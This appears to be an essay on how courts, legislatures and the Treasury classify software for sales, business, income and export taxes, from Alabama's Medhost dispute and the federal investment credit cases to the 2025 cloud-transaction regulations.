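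The rule was hard to apply to a set of programs that a hospital in Russell County bought from the company Medhost between 2012 and 2014. The hospital sought a refund of the $17,907 it had paid in sales tax. Medhost sold the same products to hospitals around the country. Its staff then studied how each hospital worked, chose among the software's built-in settings, connected the software to the hospital's other equipment and trained the employees. Medhost's chief executive testified that no programmers had taken part. He said the software would still run if moved to another hospital, but inefficiently.

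Alabama's tax tribunal thought two sentences in the state's rule contradicted each other. Under one, custom programming included programs with pre-existing components "integrated in a unique way" for one purchaser. Under the other, a modification to canned software was custom only to the extent of the modification. The tribunal reasoned that a program is a complete set of instructions, so anyone who alters some of them has made a new set, and the whole program is custom. It ordered a refund.

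A trial court overturned that order, and the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals agreed with the trial court in *Russell County Community Hospital, LLC v. State Department of Revenue* (2018). The appeals court saw no contradiction in the rule. It considered the software at the time of sale, when the hospital had chosen products that any hospital could buy and Medhost had not yet adapted them. The tribunal had considered the finished system, so it reached the opposite answer about the same software under the same rule.

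The hospital appealed again. In May 2019, the lead opinion in the Alabama Supreme Court's *Ex parte Russell County Community Hospital, LLC* upheld the tax and abandoned the distinction between standard and custom software. It held that all software is tangible personal property, including a program written for a single customer. Designing, writing, adapting or installing software is a service, which is not taxed if the seller bills it separately. How much of a sale is taxed therefore depends on how the parties document it, a choice the opinion left "strictly in the hands of the seller and purchaser".

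Other justices agreed that the hospital should lose but found this troubling. Justice Bolin objected to private parties deciding what the state could tax, and Justice Shaw warned of "artful invoicing". Both asked the legislature to intervene. Justice Bryan dissented, arguing that the revenue department's rule had the force of law and that the lead opinion had in effect deleted two of the rule's sentences without explaining why.

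The evidence about the invoices was unclear. A revenue examiner testified that Medhost charged one price for the software and its customization, but the lead opinion described separate charges for services on which Medhost had collected no tax. Invoices are easier to examine than programs, but the parties could still read these invoices differently.

The decision's authority is also uncertain. Burr & Forman's *Alabama Supreme Court Provides Guidance on Sales Taxation of Computer Software* describes the lead opinion as the view of three justices, which is not binding precedent in Alabama. A tax lawyer whom Koklanaris (2019) interviewed nevertheless expected lower courts to follow it. Another thought the court should simply have classified Medhost's products as canned software, which would have settled the case without addressing custom software. That classification seems to fit the facts better,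 given the chief executive's testimony.

Without waiting for the legislature, the Alabama Department of Revenue published *ADOR Issues Guidance on Taxability of Computer Software* (2019), which presented the decision as consistent with the department's past statements and promised to clarify its terminology. EY's *Alabama high court finds all software is tangible personal property* (2019) said the decision appeared to contradict the department's long-standing rule. Both views have some merit. A seller of modified software who already billed separately for the modifications would see little change. But a contractor who wrote an entirely new program and charged a single price for it had been exempt under the old rule, and after the decision would apparently owe tax on the whole amount.

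The Alabama Department of Revenue's new rule, *Computer Hardware And Software* (2021), took effect in January 2020. It replaces the words "canned" and "custom" with "software programming", meaning the service of developing or modifying software for a customer's particular needs. That service is exempt when the seller states the charge separately.

This bases the test on the price instead of the program. That makes it easier to apply, but by the previous section's reasoning it should also be easier to exploit, because a seller can shift part of the price from one line of an invoice to another without changing the product. A small anti-avoidance provision (one that disregards arrangements made mainly to escape a tax) stops sellers from using separate charges in an optional maintenance contract to hide the price of upgrades, but nothing similar applies to programming charges. Pennsylvania, by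 contrast, requires any separate charge for custom work to be reasonable.

### Different answers for different taxes

The Tennessee Court of Appeals relied on the state's 1976 decision in *SAP America, Inc. v. David Gerregano, Commissioner of Revenue, State of Tennessee* (2026). SAP licenses large programs that firms use to manage their accounts, staff and purchasing. It challenged an assessment of $485,061 under the state's business tax, which applies to receipts from many goods and services. The legislature had overridden the 1976 decision for sales tax but had never changed the definition of tangible property in the business tax. The judges therefore held that the decision's reasoning about tapes and punched cards still applied, and that SAP was selling intangible property outside the tax.

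A standard SAP program is tangible property under Tennessee's sales tax but intangible property under its business tax. The revenue department had argued that sales of the software were services. Both statutes start from the same general definition of tangible property, but they classify the program differently because amendments to the sales tax mention software by name.

India's Supreme Court has also classified software for two taxes, using the same label for both but with different consequences. In *Tata Consultancy Services v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), a software company argued that the standard programs it sold on discs were intangible intellectual property and so outside the state's sales tax. The tax applied to "goods", which the court interpreted as all movable property, tangible or not. It held that a program may begin as its author's idea but becomes goods once it is copied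 on to a disc and marketed. Because the definition included intangible property, the court avoided most of the American argument about tape. It did not decide how to treat custom software.

*Engineering Analysis Centre of Excellence v. Commissioner of Income Tax* (2021) concerned Indian customers and distributors who paid foreign companies for software. The income tax authorities argued that the payments were royalties, meaning payments for the use of a copyright, and that the buyers should have withheld tax from them. The court held that the buyers had received copies of programs with limited permission to use them, and no right to exploit the copyright. The payments were therefore not royalties under India's tax treaties, and the buyers had not been required to withhold tax.

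In 2021 the judges relied on their 2004 decision that a copy of a program is goods. The earlier ruling made a seller liable for sales tax, and the later one freed buyers from withholding. Louisiana's court drew the same distinction between a copy and the copyright in 1994. This distinction has carried over between jurisdictions better than the one between tangible and intangible things, probably because copyright law already separates a copy from the copyright and a judge can find the answer in the contract. The litigants were less consistent. Indian tax authorities argued that software was goods in one case and a right in the other, and in the United States the bank Norwest argued that its programs were tangible because a federal tax credit depended on it.

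### What court reports leave out

Appellate cases are good evidence of where a legal term becomes hard to apply, because judges have to give reasons. Their opinions show that "tangible" became hard to apply when a program could be delivered without a tape, "custom" when a seller adapted a standard product, and "repairs" when an update fixed nothing. The cases are also evidence against the prediction that disputes would center on mixed products. The banks in the Maryland and Vermont cases had bought standard programs on tape, and their cases reached the states' highest courts because nobody had yet settled how to classify standard programs, the main category of software.

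The amounts in dispute were also surprisingly small. The Vermont bank went to its state's supreme court over $471 and the Tennessee bank over $4,095, probably less than either spent on lawyers. They most likely went to court because a ruling would govern all their later purchases, and those of other firms. An insurance company filed a brief in support of the Tennessee bank, and a data-processing association did the same in the Maryland case. The small sums therefore don't show that little money depended on the rulings.

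Court reports overrepresent disputes, and in this field the bias was large. When the Maryland court reviewed the case law in 1983, it acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of reported cases treated software as intangible. Yet tax agencies in at least 36 states were reportedly taxing software sales by 1981, so sellers in most of the country were probably adding sales tax to their bills. The opinions contain no count of those sellers or of the customers who paid without complaint.

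The reports also appear years after the transactions. Universal bought its computer six years before the court ruled. The New Orleans case ended in 1994 and concerned taxes on software going back to 1986. The SAP decision of May 2026 concerns sales that began in 2014.

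## Court cases on whether software earns a tax credit

The investment tax credit gave companies a reason to argue that software was tangible, though most of them argued the opposite about sales tax. In the late 1970s the credit was worth 10 per cent of the price of new equipment. Congress had not defined "tangible", so software buyers told federal judges that a program was as tangible as a lathe, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) replied that it was information recorded on a cheap tape.

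### A test taken from the losing argument

The earliest disputes were about films. Walt Disney Productions claimed the credit on the full cost of its master negatives, from which it printed copies for cinemas. The IRS wanted to allow little more than the cost of the raw film. A federal court ruled for Disney in 1971, and the Senate Finance Committee endorsed the ruling the same year.

The next case involved computer tapes. A subsidiary of Texas Instruments sent sound into the seabed and recorded the echoes on magnetic tape. Technicians removed the background noise to make a second tape, which a computer turned into a picture of a vertical slice of the earth. Companies exploring for oil and gas bought copies of the pictures, and the subsidiary kept the tapes. The work cost $934,070 in 1968 and $2,243,973 in 1969. The IRS would allow the credit only on the price of the blank tape and film.

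In *Texas Instruments Incorporated v. United States* (1977), Judge Hunter, writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company. Hunter understood the government to be arguing that property is intangible "if its intrinsic value is attributable to its intangible elements". The opinion rejected that argument because the company would have nothing left if somebody destroyed the tapes and film before they were copied. Hunter reasoned that the money spent on the data was therefore money spent on the tapes.

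The government had asked what made the tapes valuable, which was the information on them. Hunter instead asked whether that value would survive the loss of the tapes, and concluded that it would not. The two questions lead to opposite conclusions for almost any original recording.

The Tax Court, a federal court for disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, first ruled on software in 1988. In 1978, investors in Rochester, New York, had formed a company to buy a program that would help nursing homes complete a new 78-page state report. The price was $3,759,500, of which the company paid $295,000 in cash and $220,450 in ordinary promissory notes. The other $3,244,050 was a nonrecourse note, a debt for which the seller could not pursue the investors' other assets. A 10 per cent credit on the full price would have been worth $375,950, more than the company had paid in cash. The seller advertised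 the credit in its offering memorandum but warned that the IRS might challenge it.

In *Ronnen v. Commissioner* (1988), Judge Clapp found that the investors had wanted to make a profit, but denied them the credit. Clapp took the wording of the government's losing 1977 argument, described it as the test the Fifth Circuit had adopted, and applied it to software in a single sentence, reasoning that the program's value came from its intangible elements. Clapp also distinguished the program from Disney's negatives, because the seller had kept the master tape and the investors did not use their copy to make others.

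The deal looks like a tax shelter, which may have made the court in Clapp reluctant to grant the credit. But the court dealt with the inflated price separately by refusing to count the nonrecourse note, which reduced the investment to $515,450 and any possible credit to about $51,500. It did not need to call software intangible to stop the investors from claiming a credit on money they might never pay.

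### Sound waves and brain waves

Comshare, a software company in Michigan, had a more sympathetic case. It bought the master source code (the version that programmers write and can alter) for several programs and used it to make products for its customers. Comshare spent about $3.5 million on these masters in fiscal 1982 and $750,000 the next year. As many as 20 people had spent more than 100,000 hours writing one of the programs. The tape that held it was longer than a football field, and Comshare's chief financial officer collected it in London and carried it home. A blank tape would have cost no more than $200. About $40,000 in tax and about $425,000 in credits depended on how fast Comshare could depreciate the masters.

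In *Comshare, Inc. v. United States of America* (1994), Judge Nelson returned to Hunter's question and ruled for the company. Comshare could not have made its products without the tapes, so the code's value depended entirely on them. The government argued that seismic tapes recorded physical events, while Comshare's tapes recorded only programmers' thoughts. Nelson rejected this distinction, writing that "sound waves and brain waves are about equally incorporeal".

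The opinion compares the tapes with the dies Romans used to strike coins. A die also gets most of its value from the design cut into it, yet nobody doubts that it is tangible. This is a serious objection to classifying property by the source of its value, because much ordinary machinery would then count as intangible if its engineering cost more than its metal.

A government expert said that the seller could have sent the code over telephone lines. Comshare's data centre director replied that affordable lines at the time lacked the capacity and reliability to carry large programs. Nelson thought the disagreement did not matter, because Comshare would still have needed a physical master at the receiving end.

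### The Tax Court changes its mind

The Tax Court took up the question again in *Norwest Corp. v. Commissioner* (1997). Norwest, a banking group in Minneapolis, had bought programs on tapes and disks between 1983 and 1986 for its mainframes, minicomputers and personal computers. A blank tape cost less than $25. Norwest could use each program indefinitely, but it had to pay again to run it on a second computer and could not sell copies. The majority, in an opinion by Judge Halpern, ruled for the bank without adopting either Clapp's test or Nelson's.

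The majority first found no important difference between programs and seismic data. Sending sound through the same rock again would produce much the same picture, just as a second programmer could write much the same program. A program also does not exist as property without a physical copy, because copyright protects a work only once it is fixed in a tangible medium. If the seismic tapes were tangible, the 1988 reasoning could not explain why software was different.

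Nelson's version had its own problem. If the knowledge behind a complicated patent were useless to a buyer without documents, the patent would be tangible, but the government could make it intangible again by proving that the seller could have sent everything by telephone. The U.S. Tax Court refused to let the answer depend on how good communications technology was at the time of the sale. Tennessee's judges had relied on the available technology in 1976, when they pointed out that a bank could have received its programs by wire. The criticism is slightly unfair to Nelson, who had said that the method of delivery did not matter, but it shows where the reasoning could lead.

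The majority also considered the statute's purpose. Congress created the credit to encourage businesses to modernize, and a 1962 Senate committee report stated that tangible personal property was "not intended to be defined narrowly here". The majority took this to mean that only legal rights and obligations, such as patents and copyrights, were intangible. A copy of a program is separate from the copyright in it. Norwest had bought copies for use in its business, which was the kind of investment Congress wanted to encourage.

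Judge Jacobs dissented in *Norwest Corp. v. Commissioner*, joined by four colleagues. The sentence from the Senate report appears beside examples such as grocery counters, printing presses and air-conditioning units, so Jacobs read it as referring to things attached to buildings, which state law might treat as real estate. The majority partly conceded this in a footnote, though it thought the words could also cover software. The dissent's main objection was that the majority had discarded the old test without supplying "a coherent standard" for property that is partly tangible and partly not. Other companies had relied on the earlier rulings and had not claimed the credit. Jacobs did agree with the majority that the quality of telephone lines should not decide the matter.

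The complaint about the missing standard is only partly fair. Asking whether the buyer received a copy or the copyright is a workable test for an ordinary licence, and Louisiana's court had used the same distinction three years earlier. The test works less well when a buyer receives both. The majority suggested that the nursing-home investors might still have lost because they had bought the right to sell the program, yet Comshare had bought similar rights and won. Judge Korner pointed out in a dissent the same day that a company might buy a program one year and the right to reproduce it the next. The program would then apparently change from tangible to intangible property, even though it was still on the same disk.

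By then the question mattered only for old purchases, because Congress had repealed the credit eleven years earlier.

### Software inside a telephone switch

Korner's dissent came in a companion case about equipment that contained software. Sprint had replaced electromechanical telephone switches with digital ones between 1982 and 1985. In the 1950s, relays had controlled how calls were routed, and later designs had used wired circuits. In a digital switch, a processor did much of that work by following a program loaded from tape. The IRS allowed the credit on the hardware but refused it on the software, although the hardware could not operate without it.

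In *Sprint Corp. v. Commissioner* (1997), Judge Halpern explains that engineers could record a switch's instructions on tape or encode them permanently on chips, and that the choice depended largely on the design of the particular switch. Sprint did not care which they chose, since it wanted a complete working switch at the lowest price. Distinguishing the tape from the equipment would therefore have divided a single product according to a design choice that did not matter to its buyer.

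The IRS also argued that Sprint did not own the software, because the contract called it a licence. Halpern concluded that Sprint did own its copies, because it had paid a fixed price, could use the software for as long as the switch lasted, bore the risk of loss and could transfer the software with the switch. In the late 1980s, Sprint had traded about 30 similar switches with another telephone company without moving any of them or asking for the manufacturer's consent. Halpern also found that Sprint's copies were tangible, for the same reasons as Norwest's.

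Long before this case, the tax treatment of software depended on how the seller invoiced it. In 1969, the IRS issued Revenue Procedure 69-21, which let a buyer who paid one price for a computer and its programs depreciate everything as hardware. If the seller stated the software's price separately, the buyer could treat the software as an intangible asset and deduct its cost evenly over five years, or over a shorter period if the program would be useful for less time. A 1971 ruling allowed the investment tax credit on software that came with a new computer.

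Suppose, using invented figures, that a computer costs $700,000 and its programs cost $300,000. A 10 per cent credit was worth $100,000 if the seller charged a single price of $1 million, but $70,000 if it priced the programs separately. In a state that charged 5 per cent sales tax but exempted separately billed software, the single price would add $15,000 in sales tax. The buyer would still come out $15,000 ahead by asking for a single price, though a buyer who could not use the credit would want separate prices.

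### One kind of software, two labels

Two pairs of cases show how the parties' arguments changed depending on which tax was at issue. The banks and telephone companies in each pair were different firms, but they had bought similar products.

| Software and tax | Owner's argument | Government's argument | Court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank program on tape, Vermont sales tax (1983) | Intangible | Tangible | Tangible |
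| Bank programs on tape, federal credit, Vermont (1988) | Tangible | Intangible | Intangible |
| Telephone switch programs, New Orleans use tax (1994) | Intangible | Tangible | Tangible |
| Telephone switch programs, federal credit (1997) | Tangible | Intangible | Tangible |

The owners and the governments swapped sides each time on whether software was tangible. One Vermont bank lost in 1983 because the state's highest court held that the physical tape was enough to make its program tangible. Another lost in 1988, in *Bank of Vermont v. United States*, because a federal judge found that its programs were intangible. The judge reasoned that a program could exist on paper or in a programmer's mind, and that the tape was just one way of conveying it.

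A company sometimes treated some of its software as tangible and some as intangible. In the same years that Sprint claimed the credit on its switch software, it deducted the cost of its other purchased programs as intangible assets under the 1969 procedure. Norwest supported its claim by noting that most states taxed software as tangible property, though few banks would have wanted software classified that way in a sales tax case. The IRS was also inconsistent. It denied that Sprint's software was tangible like the switch, but argued that if it won, Sprint should have to deduct the cost over 18 years, the period for the switch's hardware.

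In every one of these cases, the parties argued for the answer that benefited them financially. Financial interest is less useful for predicting the courts' rulings, since they found switch software tangible both when that helped the city and when it helped the company. A word can reasonably have different meanings in laws with different aims, and Congress might well have wanted to encourage purchases that a state wanted to tax. The Norwest majority did explain its answer by the purpose of the credit. The two Vermont decisions did not rely on the laws' different aims, and instead gave incompatible accounts of what a program on tape really was.

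### Congress names software and sets a period

In 1993, Congress stopped relying on the word "tangible" for software depreciation. It gave software the three-year and fifteen-year periods that Nguyen and Maine described, regardless of the medium it was delivered on. The law defines software broadly by function, as a program designed to make a computer do something the user wants.

Legislators settled the argument about tapes with a short provision that named software. They also created a new distinction between programs bought alone and programs bought as part of a business, and companies still argue about which kind they bought. In one dispute over assets that a buyer had called "in-process research and development", the IRS applied the rule for intangibles acquired with a business to at least two of four software packages. How a company acquired a program is easier to determine than whether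 code is tangible, because there are usually documents to show it.

### A list written before software mattered

Congress took longer to name software in a tax break for exporters. An American company could keep part of its export profits free of federal tax through a subsidiary called a foreign sales corporation. The benefit covered "export property", which excluded patents, copyrights and similar rights, except for "films, tapes, records, or similar reproductions, for commercial or home use". Congress first used those words in 1971, when few people bought software for their homes, and repeated them in 1984.

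Microsoft made boxed copies of its software in the United States and exported them. It also sent master copies to foreign computer makers and its own subsidiaries, which paid royalties for the right to reproduce them. The IRS accepted the boxed copies as export property but rejected the masters and disallowed deductions of $16,426,046 for 1990 and $15,340,797 for 1991. A 1987 regulation supported this distinction, although it also let record companies license master recordings for copying abroad. By accepting the boxed copies, the IRS treated a packaged program as an exported article, while in the credit cases it denied that a program on a disk was tangible.

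The outcome depended on what the items in the list had in common. In *Microsoft Corp. v. Commissioner* (2000), Judge Jacobs, who had dissented in the Norwest case, decided that it was their content and ruled against Microsoft. He read the list as covering motion pictures and sound recordings, with "similar reproductions" allowing for the same kinds of content on media not yet invented. He considered software fundamentally different because it makes a computer perform tasks.

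The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Microsoft Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2002). Judge Thompson thought the listed items were similar because they were all media that hold recorded material. "Film" can mean a motion picture and "record" can mean a piece of music, but "tape" does not naturally mean either, so it would have added nothing to a list of types of content. Congress had also considered two narrower versions in 1970, which mentioned motion pictures and broadcasting, and had passed neither. Software masters came on the same kinds of tapes and disks as music and film, so the court held that they qualified and that the regulation excluding them was invalid.

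The government warned that this reading could leave little for the rule to cover, since a company can put almost any copyrighted work on a machine-readable master. Thompson said in a footnote that the decision did not cover literary copyrights, but the objection still has force because a novel on a disk seems to fit the reasoning as well as a spreadsheet does. Thompson also answered that including software served the law's aim of supporting employment in the United States, since most of the work of developing Microsoft's programs took place there.

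Congress had already added "computer software" to the exception in 1997, while stating that the change implied nothing about earlier years. Microsoft and the IRS therefore litigated over the old wording for another five years, and by the time of the appeal Congress had repealed the whole scheme.

Part of the dispute continued after 2002. The IRS's *Industry Directive on Foreign Sales Corporation (FSC)* addressed the argument that customers' royalties paid for a bundle of rights, including patents and trademarks that the exception did not mention. The new words also led to a dispute after Congress carried them into the law that replaced the scheme. A taxpayer argued to the IRS that its patented invention qualified because it was a type of computer software, although the contract concerned patents and did not mention copyright.

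Jacobs and Thompson could disagree completely because the drafters had listed examples without saying which similarities to them mattered. Other laws that define technology by example have the same problem. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for instance, defined AI with a list of techniques, which legislators later abandoned. Adding a missing product to a list helps with that product, but it also lets owners of similar products argue that the new term covers theirs too.

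### A line based on how innovative software is

The federal research credit, which Congress created in 1981 to encourage companies to do more research, uses a different kind of boundary. By 1986 a Senate committee complained that some companies claimed the credit for virtually any expense of developing a product. Congress tightened the definition of research and was especially strict about internal-use software, meaning programs that a company develops for its own administration or for services such as banking. The legislators who negotiated the final bill said these programs should qualify only if they met three extra conditions. The software had to be innovative, for instance by cutting costs substantially. Its development had to involve significant economic risk because of technical uncertainty. Finally, the company had to be unable to buy something suitable.

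Norwest was the Tax Court's first case under this standard. While contesting its tax bill, the bank hired the accountants Coopers & Lybrand to look for research it could claim. They examined 118 software projects and concluded that 67 qualified. Norwest and the IRS chose eight of the 67 as a sample and agreed on a formula for applying the result to the other 59.

The extra conditions and the ordinary requirements for research together made seven tests. In *Norwest Corp., et al. v. Comm.* (1998), Judge Jacobs interpreted the extra conditions as requiring more technological advance than companies had to show in other fields. One of the eight projects passed in part, and the others failed.

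| Project | Spending, 1986–1991 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Banking System | $12,290,468 | Customer module qualified |
| Trust TU | $3,590,629 | Failed |
| General Ledger | $1,147,800 | Failed |
| Money Transfer | $982,778 | Failed |
| Success | $980,998 | Failed |
| Cyborg Payroll | $553,248 | Failed |
| Trust Payment | $548,350 | Failed |
| Debit Card | $458,005 | Failed |

Norwest developed the Strategic Banking System with another bank and a computer services company. Banks had kept each account in a separate system, so an employee looking at a customer's savings could not see the same customer's loan. The new system organized everything around the customer. Jacobs found that its customer module had advanced computer science, but the rest of the system did not earn the credit. The project accounted for 60 per cent of the spending in the sample, so it was a larger share of Norwest's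 effort than the count of one in eight suggests.

Norwest's debit card project failed the tests even though the work was difficult and commercially useful. Norwest was the first bank to install and test a particular connection between its cash-machine software and Visa's network. Messages about purchases often failed, which could have let customers buy things without paying. Four or five technicians spent four or five months redesigning and retesting the code, and the bank launched its card about three months before its nearest competitor.

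A company cannot meet a standard like this by changing an invoice or replacing a tape, but it can describe routine programming as research, much as some companies now exaggerate their use of AI. Whoever checks the claim bears the expense. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards fits the case closely. The negotiators set out their three conditions in one paragraph. Twelve years later, the Tax Court needed expert witnesses on both sides and a 115-page opinion to apply them to eight projects at one bank.

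The Treasury proposed regulations in 1997 that required "a high threshold of innovation", but did not settle the rule until 2016. The current regulations use that phrase as the name of the test and keep the three conditions in much the same form. An improvement must be measurable, substantial and economically significant, and the uncertainty must be technical. A company does not qualify just by spending a lot on a project that might not pay for itself.

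The larger change was to the definition of internal-use software, the category that faces the test. It now means programs for general and administrative functions, namely financial management, personnel and support services. Software that lets customers or other outsiders start transactions or look at their data generally falls outside it. For programs that serve both purposes, a safe harbour lets a company count a quarter of the spending on the mixed part if it expects outsiders to account for at least 10 per cent of the use. Norwest's payroll system would still face the high threshold, but its debit card system would probably have to meet only the ordinary tests for research, because it existed to handle customers' purchases.

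## How agencies and legislatures separated software from services

The Treasury took nineteen years to settle what counted as internal-use software, but the rules it finished in 1998 for classifying software payments between the United States and other countries have lasted well. The classification matters because federal tax law treats a sale, a rental, a licence and a service differently, especially in deciding which country the income comes from. Rent generally comes from where the customer uses the property, while a fee for services comes from where the provider does the work. In January 2025 the Treasury extended the rules to digital books, films and music, and to software that customers use over the internet. It published the new text and its reasons in the Federal Register (2025) as Treasury Decision (TD) 10022.

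### Four kinds of software transaction

The 1998 regulations divided transactions in computer programs into four categories. The 2025 version keeps all four and illustrates them with examples like these.

| What the customer gets | Example |
|---|---|
| A right in the copyright | A computer maker may copy a program on to every machine it sells |
| A copy of the program | A customer buys a program on a disk or downloads it |
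| Development services | A programmer writes a program that the customer will own, at the customer's risk |
| Know-how | An engineer teaches another company secret programming techniques |

A customer who gets a copy of a program has either bought or rented it, depending on who has the benefits and burdens of ownership. If the customer may use a program on a disk forever, the transaction is a sale, even if the vendor calls it a licence on the wrapper. It is a lease if the customer may use the program for only a week, whether the customer then returns the disk, destroys it or keeps it after the program locks automatically.

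Courts in Louisiana and India relied on the same distinction between a copy and the copyright. This distinction allows the Treasury to treat a disk and a download alike without deciding whether a copy of a program is tangible. In 1998 the Treasury said it was considering guidance on that question for some other parts of the tax code. When a commenter raised the question again, the Treasury replied in 2025 that it was outside the scope of the regulations. The classification has therefore worked for 27 years without settling the question that occupied the courts in the investment credit cases, although other tax provisions still depend on the answer.

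The Treasury also treats custom work differently from how most states do. In one example, a seller rewrites parts of a standard program to fit the accounting rules of the customer's country but keeps the copyright. The Treasury treats the customer as having bought copies, with no separate service. Many states would exempt the charge for the rewriting if it were billed separately. The federal treatment depends on who owns the result and who bears the risk of failure, and the parties can't change those just by billing the work separately.

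Copyright is less useful for classifying sales of material that it does not protect, such as a plain list of recipes. Anyone who receives such a list may copy and publish it unless a contract forbids this. If the regulations covered the list, they would therefore generally treat its sale as a transfer of publishing rights, even if the customer only wanted to use the recipes. Commenters asked the Treasury to cover this material, but it refused because the result would often make no economic sense.

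### One answer for every cloud transaction

A customer who uses software over the internet may receive neither a copy nor any right in the copyright, so the transaction fits none of the four categories. In August 2019 the Treasury proposed to classify each of these transactions as either a lease of the provider's property or a service. The classification would depend on a list of factors, most of which came from a statute about leases that the parties call service contracts.

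The Treasury asked the public for realistic examples of cloud transactions that would be leases. Several commenters said they could not identify one. Another asked for an example in the final regulations but did not suggest any facts for it. The Treasury could not find one either, so the 2025 rules treat every cloud transaction as a service. Its main reason was that the provider normally keeps possession and control of the servers and software, and can replace them with similar ones without asking the customer. It also expected companies and the IRS to find a definite rule easier to apply.

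Dropping the test seems right, since companies would have had to work through the factors to reach the same answer every time. Even so, the proposal had stood for more than five years. Without the test, more depends on the definition of a cloud transaction. The definition covers "on-demand network access" to computer hardware, digital content or similar resources, and excludes access that only lets a customer download content to keep and use on a device.

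One of the Treasury's examples applies that definition to servers in the customer's own building. The provider owns and operates the servers and reserves them for that customer, who reaches them through the provider's network and pays for the computing power available. The Treasury still treats this as a cloud transaction. If the provider had only supplied a server for the customer to use, the cloud rules would not apply. Some difficult cases therefore fall outside the rule, and the old factors could still decide whether such an arrangement is a lease.

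Commenters also objected to the line between streaming and temporary downloads. Downloading a film for a week counts as renting a copy, while streaming it for a week counts as receiving a service. One commenter argued that the two are functionally the same, and that the choice between them usually depends on memory and connection speeds. The Treasury answered that a download uses the customer's storage and can be watched without a connection, which matters on an aeroplane but makes little difference at home. Weisbach's advice to tax close substitutes alike would favour the commenter. The Treasury preferred a distinction it had used consistently since 1998 and that companies could apply without examining each case.

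### Products that are partly online

Many products combine a download with an online service. Under the 1998 rules and the 2019 proposal, a company had to classify each part of such a deal separately unless the part was de minimis, meaning too small to matter. Commenters pointed to video games that customers download but mostly play online, and to antivirus programs that run partly on the user's computer and partly on the company's servers. A company selling these would have to decide which parts were de minimis and divide the price among the rest.

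The 2025 rules replace this with a predominant-character test, which classifies the whole transaction by the element that provides the primary benefit or value to the customer. If the seller cannot reasonably determine this, it considers what a typical customer values, using data on how customers use the product. Without such data, it considers evidence such as its marketing, what each part cost to develop and what the parts sell for separately.

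The Treasury applies the test to two similar packages of office software. For each, the customer pays a monthly fee and its employees download an app that locks when the subscription ends. In one package, most functions need an internet connection, and the seller has found that customers mainly value online access. The Treasury classifies that package as a service. The other package's main functions all work offline, and it uses the connection only for extras such as document templates, so the Treasury treats it as the lease of a copy.

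The test is simpler than dividing the price, but it creates a notch, where a small shift in value can reclassify all the income. Suppose an office package costs $100 a month, and customers get $60 of value from its offline functions and $40 from its online ones. The seller would have had $60 of rent and $40 of service income under the old approach, but has $100 of rent under the new test. If the seller later moves some functions online and the values become $45 and $55, $15 would change from rent to service income under the old approach, and the whole $100 would change under the new test.

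A seller could change its tax by moving functions online, but customers care where their software runs, so this would be harder than rewording a contract. The seller may find it easier to influence the evidence. The regulations require reasonable efforts to identify existing data but do not require a seller to produce data it would not otherwise develop. A seller that expects unfavorable usage data therefore has a reason not to collect them and can rely on its advertising instead. In another example, a shop that has no information about how customers play a game with online and offline modes may treat the game as a copy because the publisher mainly advertised the offline story.

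The Treasury did act against manipulation in a related rule about where a sale takes place. The source of income from a sale could depend on where ownership passed to the buyer, which the parties could specify in their contract. For physical goods, this choice determines who bears the loss if the goods are damaged on the way, but a seller can replace a download at virtually no cost, so sellers of downloads could choose the source of their income with almost no other consequences. The 2025 rules use the buyer's billing address, with an anti-avoidance rule for cases such as a buyer who rents a post-office box abroad for tax reasons.

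These rules apply only to international parts of the tax code. Commenters wanted the Treasury to extend the classification of digital content to the whole code, partly because federal tax law could otherwise classify a single transaction in two different ways. The Treasury asked for further comments instead of deciding.

### Licences and hosting in Tennessee

State courts don't have to follow the Treasury's categories, and the Tennessee Court of Appeals treated some cloud software differently in its SAP decision of May 2026. It placed SAP's licences outside the state's business tax, both for programs that customers downloaded and for those they used over the internet on SAP's servers. The court accepted that the product was the same and that only the way customers reached it differed.

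SAP also sold cloud hosting. A customer that had licensed SAP's software but did not want to run a data centre could pay a subscription to use SAP's machines. SAP argued that this was a lease of equipment located outside Tennessee, which would not be taxable. The trial court agreed, because the customer would otherwise have had to buy similar equipment.

The appeals court applied the true-object test and reached the opposite result. It reasoned that a lease gives the customer possession and control, whereas SAP managed the equipment itself. To escape the tax, SAP had repeatedly emphasized that none of the equipment was in Tennessee, but this also helped show that customers had not taken possession of anything. They had bought access to SAP's infrastructure, and the court classified that access as a taxable service. The Treasury had rejected the lease classification for much the same reason.

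The court's distinction between licences and hosting is less convincing for software that customers use over the internet. That software also runs on SAP's servers, and the Treasury would generally call the transaction a service. The Tennessee court treated it as a licence without separately considering how much of its value came from the servers. The court could avoid that question more easily because SAP sold hosting as a separate product. A single subscription to the same software and computing power would be harder to classify.

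The decision also left the amount of tax uncertain. Of the tax assessed, $43,154.83 was for support, training and consulting, which both courts found taxable. The remaining $441,906.17 covered licences and hosting, and the court could not tell from the record how much belonged to each. That amount still had to be divided, even though the case involved separately sold products.

SAP and Tennessee also disagreed about the word "delivered", because Tennessee taxes services that an out-of-state company delivers to a location in the state. SAP said that it had delivered nothing physical and could not know where customers used its services. The court held that electronic access counted as delivery and allowed the state to rely on the "ship to" addresses on SAP's invoices, although SAP may have shipped nothing there. Those addresses were the best information available, and Tennessee law required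 SAP to prove them wrong.

Under Tennessee's sales tax, by contrast, the true-object test can make a sale taxable by classifying it as software. Aprio's *When in Doubt, the “True Object” is Taxable Software* (2026) describes a state ruling on a company that charged subscription fees for a mobile healthcare product. The revenue department decided that customers were really buying software, so it taxed the fees. A seller in Tennessee therefore benefits if its product counts as software under the business tax and as something else under the sales tax. In *Tennessee Court of Appeals confirms sales of software are not subject to business tax*, the law firm Reed Smith advised companies seeking business tax refunds to separate their licence receipts from hosting and other services. It also noted that either side might still appeal.

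### Tax software that consults a remote AI model

Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the SAP case was unusually easy because the company sold and billed its products separately. In *AI Highlights States’ Need to Clarify Cloud Service Taxability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), he uses a desktop tax-preparation program to show how quickly the question becomes harder.

In the simplest version, the program does its calculations on the customer's computer and sends only ambiguous entries to a remote AI model, which classifies them. Leahey thinks the customer is probably still buying software. If the remote model instead recommends positions to take on the return, analyses audit risk and suggests ways to save tax, the customer might be buying remote analysis and using the desktop program to reach it. In a third version, the customer pays according to how much they use the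 model, stores data with the seller and cannot do much without the seller's servers. Leahey thinks calling that a software licence would describe only a minor part of what the customer is buying.

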